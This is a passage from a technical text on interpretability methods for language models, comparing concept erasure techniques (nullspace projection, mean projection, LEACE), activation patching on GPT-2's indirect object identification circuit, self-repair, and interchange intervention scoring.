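We can learn little from this test about whether BERT uses dependency labels, which give each word's grammatical relation to another word, even though they appear to matter most. Erasing them meant removing 738 directions from activations of only 768 numbers. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%, so both edits destroyed almost everything. Giving BERT the labels again restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed other information that BERT needed.

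The evidence is better for the 12 part-of-speech tags, where erasure lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by fewer than 5. When the words were hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT also began to predict words like "rotate" and "say" where it had previously predicted "and" and "of". It seems to have used the tags partly to choose between grammatical words and words with more content.

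When the labels are given back, the retrained step may learn to use them even if BERT had ignored them, so a recovery in accuracy is weaker evidence that BERT used them. Retraining with the labels also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when nothing had been erased, so a complete recovery would reach 97 or 98%, rather than the original 94%.

### Removing fewer directions

Nullspace projection removes so many directions because each round removes whatever a newly trained probe finds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection, which instead takes the average activation for each label, subtracts the average for all the others, and removes the resulting direction. In one test, a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of nullspace projection, and it disturbed the other relations between words less.

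*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are the right target. A linear classifier's average score for a class is the same as its score at the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average, then no linear classifier can achieve a lower prediction loss than a constant guess, and the paper proves that the reverse holds too. Its method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change:

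r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that then correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the resulting part of the activation. With two labels, P keeps a single direction.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about where a model uses a variable. When *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, its own method removed 17 independent directions, while nullspace projection removed 360 and still didn't fully erase the tags. Nullspace projection did the most harm at layer 6, which would suggest that BERT relied on the tags there. The LEACE method had little effect before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11.

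Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran the original controls with all three methods. Each cell below gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after the erasure, followed by its accuracy after the removal of equally many random directions:

| Method | Dependency labels (%) | 45 part-of-speech tags (%) | 12 part-of-speech tags (%) |
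|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In two of the three cases, random projections did more damage than nullspace projection. For the 45 tags, this reversed the original finding. The number of rounds depends partly on the probes' random starting weights, and this time nullspace projection removed 765 directions instead of 585.

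The random control also removed more than it should have. An activation of 768 numbers has only 768 independent directions, so removing 765 random ones leaves almost nothing, and removing 779, the number used for dependency labels, leaves nothing. The directions that nullspace projection finds seem to overlap. In the runs with hidden words, it removed 738 directions for dependency labels, but the activations lost only 425 independent directions. The failure of nullspace projection to do more damage than the random control is therefore no evidence that BERT ignores these properties.

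Mean projection and LEACE avoid the problem because they remove at most 45 directions. Removing that many random directions barely affected BERT, while erasing the properties lowered accuracy by 4 to 29 points. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to almost 97% in every case. This is good evidence that BERT's final step depends on information linked to all three properties. It is less certain how much it depends on that information, because erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy twice as much with mean projection as with LEACE.

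### Damage to correlated information

Erasing a property can harm a model that never used it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, using classifiers they had trained not to use a particular concept. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". The concept had the same value in every training example, so the classifier had no reason to rely on it.

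They then erased negation by nullspace projection. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used negation. A control that erased random directions would probably not have revealed the mistake, since erasing random directions rarely removes information that the classifier needs.

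Suppose an activation holds two numbers, m and p. The classifier looks only at whether m is positive, and p carries the concept. A probe for the concept could be perfectly accurate using p alone. But Kumar and colleagues prove that it will also give weight to m if m helps to separate the examples closest to the boundary, because this widens the gap between the classes. If the probe's weights are 0.6 for m and 0.8 for p, erasing its direction replaces m with

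m′ = 0.64m − 0.48p

An input with m = 1 and p = 2 now has m′ = −0.32, and the classifier's answer flips. The erasure has made the classifier depend on the concept, which it did not use before.

LEACE makes a smaller change, but it still has to alter anything that is linearly correlated with the property. Suppose one neuron in the equality network holds L, which is 1 if the left pair matches and 0 if not, and another holds R, the same for the right pair. Each pair matches half the time, and L and R agree on 90% of inputs. The average of R is then 0.9 when the left pair matches and 0.1 when it doesn't. To erase L, LEACE sets the first neuron to ½ and changes the second to

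R′ = R − 0.8(L − ½)

The average of R′ is ½ in both cases, as LEACE requires. But R′ is 0.6 or 1.4 instead of 1 when the right pair matches, and −0.4 or 0.4 instead of 0 when it doesn't. Later layers that need the exact value of R may make errors even if they never used L.

Information about the left equality also remains after erasure. Among inputs whose right pair matches, R′ is 0.6 if the left pair matches too and 1.4 if it doesn't. LEACE guarantees that a linear classifier cannot predict L across all inputs, but not among inputs that share the same R. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts the overall guarantee with a constraint that applies separately within each class of the main task. As with probes, both problems disappear if L and R are independent in the data, but this is harder to arrange for ordinary text.

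### Copies and reconstruction

A model may also keep using a variable that researchers believe they have erased. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time and probed the layers after it. When they erased the tags from any of the first seven layers, probe accuracy in later layers was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Later layers had presumably rebuilt the tags from traces that no linear classifier could detect.

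*LEACE* erases the property from every layer so that later layers can't reconstruct it. It edits the first layer's activations, runs them through the next layer, and computes a new edit for the result. Erasing part-of-speech tags this way raised the prediction loss of the language model LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, and the paper attributes the larger increase to additional damage.

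LEACE may do such damage too. Using it to erase part of speech raised the loss of another model, Pythia-12B, to 3.20, higher than the 2.66 that would come from predicting each token from its overall frequency. Losing only the part of speech should not make a model worse than one that ignores the context.

Copies within a layer cause a similar problem. If an equality network stored the left equality in two places and could work from either, erasing one copy would not change the network's output. Testing each copy in turn would suggest that it used neither. Other components may also compensate for the erasure by adjusting their output. Zhang and colleagues saw possible signs of copying in the model Emu3, where removing a direction from the early layers or from the late layers had very similar effects across tasks.

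### Changing a value instead of deleting it

Erasure tests only whether a model needs a variable. If erasing part-of-speech tags makes BERT worse at predicting words, BERT might be using the tags to choose the right kind of word or to work out which words belong together. Changing the variable's value, as in the equality task, is a more specific test.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared methods that tried to erase whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural with methods that tried to switch it. BERT had to choose a verb form for sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". Canby and colleagues checked the edited activations with new probes, trained on separate data in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent.

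They measured completeness, or how fully an edit had its intended effect. If p is the probability that the new probe gives to "plural", then the completeness of a switch from singular to plural is p, and the completeness of an erasure is 1 − 2|p − ½|, since the probe should no longer favour either value. Selectivity here means how little the edit changed the probe's output for the other noun. This is different from Hewitt and Liang's use of the word. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. In BERT's last layer, the best setting of each method gave these scores:

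| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch using a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as nullspace projection, but it pushes each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. Canby and colleagues suggest that AlterRep scores better because it aims for activations that an ordinary phrase like "the boys with the keys" could produce, whereas erasure aims for a subject that is neither singular nor plural, which no English phrase has. The probes used to check the erasures were not trained on such activations, so they may have given confident answers when there was nothing left to detect. The low completeness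 of the erasures may therefore be partly a measurement error. No method was reliable in every layer. The non-linear switches did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

BERT originally chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. At most settings of AlterRep, its accuracy fell almost to zero, so it nearly always chose the form that agreed with the switched number. Random damage would have left it right about half the time, so this result is much more specific evidence than a fall in accuracy after an erasure. But the edit was in the last layer, immediately before the choice of word, so the result is little evidence of how BERT had worked out the subject's number.

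A switch from "is" to "are" also proves little if the edit was designed to produce it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probe with an edit that moves the activation in whichever direction most increases the model's preference for, say, "are" over "is". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, this gave higher reliability scores than earlier methods. The method is useful for controlling a model's output, but the change of verb doesn't show whether the model uses grammatical number, because the edit would favour "are" whatever the model's reason for choosing between the two words.

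## Activation patching and what a swapped activation carries

Methods such as AlterRep, which switch a variable's value by pushing an activation in some direction, need a probe to find that direction. Activation patching needs no probe because it takes the replacement activation from the same network running on another input, which also ensures that the network really produces that activation. The swaps that distinguished between the accounts of the equality task were activation patches. However, a whole activation carries everything the network encodes at that place, so the results are harder to interpret than one might expect from the procedure.

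### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the technique in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". With the Louvre as the source and the Colosseum as the base, a patching experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the source input and store the activation of one component, such as an MLP layer.
2. Run the model on the base input and record its output.
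3. Run the base input again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one. Later layers compute as usual from the altered activation.
4. Compare the outputs of the two base runs.
5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If the patch moves the model's answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something that differs between the two prompts and that later layers use. Setting the component to zero would be a less specific test, because it would also remove whatever the component encodes about the prompt's language or the kind of statement it makes. The patch preserves that information because the two prompts share those properties. To find where the model encodes the language, a researcher could instead use the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source.

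The comparison in the fourth step needs a metric. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The most common metric is the logit difference between two candidate answers:

LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so adding 1 to the logit difference makes "Paris" about 2.7 times as likely relative to "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), who compared versions of the method in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the result:

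effect = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the patched run favours the source's answer as strongly as the source run did. Logit differences suit transformers because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so, apart from a final rescaling of that stream, adds its own amount to the logit difference.

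### Restoring an answer or breaking it

Researchers usually call the input with the expected answer "clean" and the altered input "corrupted". In denoising, they copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the expected answer. In noising, they copy a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether it changes the answer. The two methods can give opposite results.

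Suppose component C computes its output from components A and B. The clean input turns A and B on, and the corrupted input turns both off.

| Rule for C | Restoring A in the corrupted run | Breaking A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | C stays off, because B is off | C turns off |
| A OR B | C turns on | C stays on, because B is on |

The results for B are the same. Breaking therefore finds both inputs to an AND gate but neither input to an OR gate, and restoring does the reverse. An equality network with two usable copies of the left equality acts as an OR gate, so breaking one copy at a time misses both, as erasure does.

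Restoring can also miss the early steps of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its stored activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since the word "Peace" is still missing. Yet breaking either the head or the neuron removes the answer.

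The gap between the two directions has a simple formula. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Let Y be the metric. The damage from breaking a component minus the gain from restoring it is

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(clean, component corrupted) − Y(corrupted, component clean) + Y(corrupted)

For A in the AND gate this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and in the OR gate it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It is zero when the component's contribution simply adds to that of the rest of the network. Researchers can therefore run both kinds of patch to measure how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

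### Indirect object identification

Much of what researchers know about patching comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. An obvious way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

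The model was GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. It preferred the indirect object to the subject in 99.3% of sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that carries out the task in three stages:

- Nine heads detect the repetition. Some act at the second "John" and attend to the first one or to the word after it.
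- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They bring in information about the repeated name, which makes later heads attend less to it.
- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. The remaining eight are backups, which matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

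Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, whereas path patching changes only what one head sends to one chosen destination and holds the other attention heads at their usual values. This separates a head's direct influence from influence that passes through another head. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. Patching each head's direct path to the output showed that three heads pushed the output strongly towards the right name and two pushed it away. Further patches then identified the heads that influenced those three.

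Other evidence supported the proposed roles. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with that head's average on sentences with three unrelated names. Consistent with this account, adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" confused the model, raising its error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one that repeated "John" lowered it to 0.4%.

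### What the choice of inputs tests

The S-inhibition heads could carry the repeated name itself, "John", as a name to avoid, or the position where it first appeared, as a position to avoid. An obvious test is to replace the second "John" with "Mary" and patch the heads' outputs from the new sentence into the old one. The logit difference falls from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now answers "John". Both hypotheses predict this result, because the swap changes the position as well as the name. The repeated name appears second in the opening clause of the old sentence and first in that of the new one.

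Wang and colleagues separated the two by varying the source sentences. The table uses the example sentence, with Mary and John in the opening clause and John as the giver, to illustrate each kind of source:

| Names in the source: opening clause, then giver | Repeated name | Place of its first mention | Logit difference after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John; John | John | Second | 3.55 |
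| Alice, Bob; Bob | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John, Mary; Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John, Mary; John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice; Bob | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
| Mary, John; Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

Changing only the place reverses the model's answer, and changing only the name does not. The results roughly fit a sum,

LD ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the place is unchanged and −1 if it is switched, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the base sentence. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information, and the place has more than twice the effect. The obvious experiment would have given a large, clean result and left the more important variable undiscovered.

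"Place" is still ambiguous, since it could mean the position in the whole sentence, the distance back from the second mention, or whether the name came first or second. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences with longer openings, which put both mentions later but kept them the same distance apart. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, which is evidence against position in the whole sentence. They expect that the signal is mostly the distance, but the test also kept the names in the same order, so it cannot distinguish distance from order.

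The main limit on patching whole activations is that a large effect does not show which difference between the two inputs the component carries. It shows only that the component carries some difference and that later layers use it. A better pair of inputs changes the suspected variable and keeps other candidate variables fixed, but this can only rule out candidates that the researcher thought of. Later sections describe two refinements, predicting the patched model's exact answer for many different pairs and patching only some directions of the activation.

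The choice of pair also determines which components patching finds. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time in corrupted IOI sentences and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the sentences by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced both names in the opening clause with random ones, they found all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

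The second experiment probably creates an AND gate. In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to", restoring an S-inhibition head can still steer attention from the second place to the first. But the name there is now Alice, and the metric compares only Mary with John. The S-inhibition heads' role in the model's method is unchanged, but patching with this pair of inputs cannot reveal it.

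Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts when exploring a model, because they make it easier to work out what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary every variable in the hypothesis. Narrow differences also tend to reduce the interaction between a component and the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of breaking them and again by the effect of restoring them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the IOI prompts differed by a swap of the names, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15.

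### Noise and metrics

Some researchers corrupt the input by adding random noise to the activations of its key words instead of writing a second prompt, which is convenient when no natural alternative prompt exists. The noise is large, typically with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors, and nothing like it occurred in training.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on factual questions, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. An influential 2022 study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly in MLP layers in the early middle of the network. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The peak was much weaker when they replaced the landmark with another one. Across window sizes, it was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.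 On some arithmetic problems in another model, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

In the IOI task, noise appears to disrupt the mechanism being studied. On clean sentences, the name movers direct 58% of their attention to the indirect object. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" redirects that attention to the other name, as expected from the circuit, while noise splits it, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovers the whole logit difference after replacement (an effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so relying on noise would lead a researcher to underestimate these heads. Noise also makes one early head that helps with the task appear to harm it. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible.

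Patching can also miss components because of the metric. Zhang and Nanda found both negative name movers when they used the logit difference, but only one when they used the probability of the right name. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching the missing head lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as unusual. When they replaced all three names, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and they found neither negative head with this metric.

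Probabilities also exaggerate some effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit might raise the answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when a patch changes which answer ranks higher. If ten heads each contribute a tenth of the preference for "Mary", accuracy may show no effect for any of them, or an effect only for the one whose patch happens to change the ranking.

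The logit difference can also produce false positives. A corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model can bring the two logits closer together and look like a partial recovery. Checking the logits separately helps to detect this. The logit difference is also unaffected by any component that raises both names' logits equally. That is useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but such a component could be essential to a hypothesis about how the model predicts that a name should come next.

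### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all three name movers with their averages. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads appear to produce the answer, because other heads compensated. Eight backup name movers now wrote the right name to the output, and one of the negative name movers began to contribute to the right answer instead of working against it.

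Compensation by other components is a serious source of false negatives in activation patching. A component can carry a variable that the model uses in every ordinary run, yet patching it can have almost no effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation under somewhat different conditions. Removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

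Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had developed spares because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables neurons. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Hydra Effect* on a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

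In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, whereas it should usually be larger if later layers depended on the missing output. Around the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, a response McGrath and colleagues named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the model's top answer, also compensated by pushing it down less when the attention layer had not raised it.

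Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

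Part of this repair comes from plain arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If S′ is the new value, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

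Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so more than half of the head's contribution seems to have been unnecessary, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Replacing activations with zeros can make the problem worse, because zeros shrink the residual stream more than an activation from another input does.

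Another part comes from components that already opposed the head before it was removed. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x. That small effect is an accurate measure of what the pair contributes together, but a poor guide to what the first component carries. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is of this kind. In the IOI task, all seven heads that fit its model of the effect already opposed the name movers' signal in the intact network.

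The share of the repair due to each of these causes varies. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the shares in GPT-2 XL after ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text were removed. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from heads that stopped suppressing the answer, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers that changed their contributions, and the remaining 0.14 from the rescaling.

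Opposition between components may be common in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, and it scaled the correction to the size of that contribution. They did not find this in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the IOI results. But in models with this pattern, patching one layer also changes the next layer's correction, so the measured effect combines the patch's own effect with that change.

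Rushing and Nanda suggest that repair does only limited damage to the search for circuits. It is usually incomplete, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even if most of their effect disappears. The risk of missing a component is greater for borderline components, and on narrow tasks like IOI, where repair can be almost complete.

Backups themselves are harder to find, because a backup that does nothing in the intact model looks exactly like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on each component's behaviour in the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their solution is to measure every head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them:

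score = effect of removing the head when the name movers are gone − effect when they are present

They tested how well this score separates the eight known backups from the other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separation was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. It fell to about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the right heads. The method can find a component's backups only if researchers already know about that component.

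Restoring activations instead of breaking them doesn't solve the problem either. Name movers and their backups behave like an OR gate, so restoring one can reveal an effect that breaking one would miss. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring gives scores near zero to some of the heads that detect repetition, because those heads matter only when others are also active.

### Patching two places at once

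Compensation is one way the effects of separate patches fail to add up, and the equality task shows another. When both pairs in the input match, the answer is true. Changing either the left or the right equality alone makes the answer false. Changing both makes it true again, whereas adding the separate effects would predict an even more certain "false".

Real networks show such departures too. When Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.68, less than patching only the 26 heads in the circuit.

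Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) worked out exactly what separate patches can miss in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose component A feeds into component B, and one number describes the output of each: a for A and b for B. In the simplest case, B's output depends on A's through a straight line, b = ma + c. The clean value of a is a₀. Patching one component at a time then reaches only two lines in the plane of a and b:

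- Patching A lets B recompute, so the point (a, b) stays on the line b = ma + c.
- Patching B leaves A unchanged, so the point stays on the line a = a₀.

Now consider the term

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The second factor is zero on the first line and the first factor is zero on the second, so g is zero on both. A researcher could therefore add any multiple of g to a theory of how the output depends on a and b, and the new theory would fit every patch to A or B alone exactly as well as the old one. The two theories disagree only when A changes and B does not take the value that A would normally give it. For example, suppose b normally equals a and both start at 0. Patching A to 1 gives the point (1, 1), and patching B to 1 gives (0, 1), so g is zero both times. Setting A to 1 while holding B at 0 gives (1, 0), where g is −1.

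The number of such blind spots grows with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues consider all theories in which the output is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, such a polynomial has ten coefficients. Each line can fix at most three of them, plus one that the lines share because they cross at the clean point. Single patches therefore fix seven coefficients and leave three, or 30.0%, undetermined. With five components, they fix 16 of the 56 coefficients and leave 71.4% undetermined.

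These figures apply to idealised straight-line connections. If B depends on A through a typical normalisation step, only terms of degree five or higher can be completely hidden, and with the softmax function that attention heads use, no polynomial term can be. In a trained network the points also scatter around the lines, so g is small but not zero. Kadu and colleagues therefore measured how visible g would be in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They compared the average square of g over states reached by patching one attention layer at a time with its average over states reached by patching two together. In 171 runs, the average was more than ten times larger with joint patching.

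That result concerns what an experiment could detect. It doesn't show that the networks contain such an interaction. To check for one directly, Kadu and colleagues propose a test with four measurements:

T = Y(A and B changed) − Y(A changed, B held) − Y(B changed) + Y(neither changed)

Here "held" means that the experimenter forces B to keep its clean output instead of letting it respond to A. If T is zero, B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Ordinary patching supplies only the last two measurements, so the test needs two extra runs for each pair of replacement values. In the equality example, if "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, T is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, its maximum value.

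Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. They tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs in each of 31 runs. In the median run, T was typically 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect. The largest T in a typical run was 17.4% of that effect. In a second experiment on 24 new prompts, T stayed within both preregistered limits for all eight sentence types. So the interaction that single patches could have missed was small for these heads.

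However, the test sets the name mover's output directly, so it leaves out the main way S-inhibition heads are thought to work, which is by changing what the name movers attend to and copy. It shows that the effects of the two outputs nearly add up once both outputs are fixed. This result does not apply to other pairs of heads in the same circuit. The name movers and their backups interact strongly, as shown by the 1.9-fold damage from removing them together. Checking every pair among GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint tests for each pair of prompts, before considering groups of three or more, so in practice researchers need a hypothesis about which components to patch together.

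## Interchange tests and causal scrubbing

Activation patching can show that a component carries some difference between two inputs, but not which difference. In an interchange test, the researcher also replaces the component's activation on one input with its activation on another, but first uses a hypothesised algorithm to predict the network's new answer. If the component carries the hypothesised variable, every prediction should be correct.

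The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network, where the alignment map determines which changes correspond. An algorithm can therefore give the right answer on every input without being an abstraction of the network.

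To test whether some place in a network carries the left equality, a researcher takes a base input and a source input and does the following:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note whether its left pair matches.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the source's value for the left equality. The result is the predicted answer.
3. Run the network on the base, but with the source's activation at the chosen place.
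4. Check whether the network gives the predicted answer.

In *Causal Abstraction*, an activation stands for whatever value the variable has on the input that produced it, so the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which activations mean "match". If two inputs produce the same activation but have different values of the variable, the hypothesis is false for that location in the network.

Researchers can test every swap when a network has few enough possible inputs. *Causal Abstraction* does this for a hand-built equality network with three possible symbols and therefore 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for swapping one equality, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources for swapping both. The network gives the predicted answer every time. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this, so researchers test a sample of swaps and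 report how many succeed.

### Scoring the swaps

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Let N(b, s) be the network's answer after a swap from source s into base b, and let A(b, s) be the algorithm's prediction. For n pairs of inputs,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

The term in the sum is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a researcher believes that a place in a network carries the left equality. The table shows the answers this hypothesis predicts for four pairs, along with the answers of two networks for which it is false. In one, the place carries a copy of x1, and in the other, later layers ignore the place.

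| Base | Source | Prediction | Network with a copy of x1 | Network that ignores the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a,a,b,c) | (d,d,e,e) | false | true | false |
| (a,b,c,c) | (d,d,e,f) | true | false | false |
| (a,a,b,b) | (d,e,f,f) | false | false | true |
| (a,b,c,d) | (e,f,g,g) | true | true | true |

Each network matches the prediction on two of the four pairs, so both have an IIA of 50%. The last pair counts toward both scores, although it can't distinguish the hypothesis from either rival. Only the second pair distinguishes the hypothesis from both.

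If a share u of the pairs cannot tell the hypothesis apart from the truth, a false hypothesis scores at least u. If four in every five pairs are uninformative, it would score 80% even if it failed on all the others. In the extreme case, the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and, as *Causal Abstraction* points out, IIA becomes the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

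Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing pairs on which the hypothesis and its rivals predict different answers. If they use a random sample instead, they can calculate each rival's score on the same pairs. In the equality task, a place with no effect scores about 50% when half of all left pairs match, so an IIA of 80% is only three fifths of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. Neither precaution exposes a place that holds both x1 and x2 without comparing them, since swapping its contents still produces the predicted answer every time.

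### What an IIA of 80% can mean

An IIA of 80% may belong to a rough hypothesis, whose predictions fail now and then on all kinds of input. It may also belong to a hypothesis that is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. These cases call for different responses, but the score is the same. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a way to tell them apart:

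1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find a place in the network where the hypothesis has some success.
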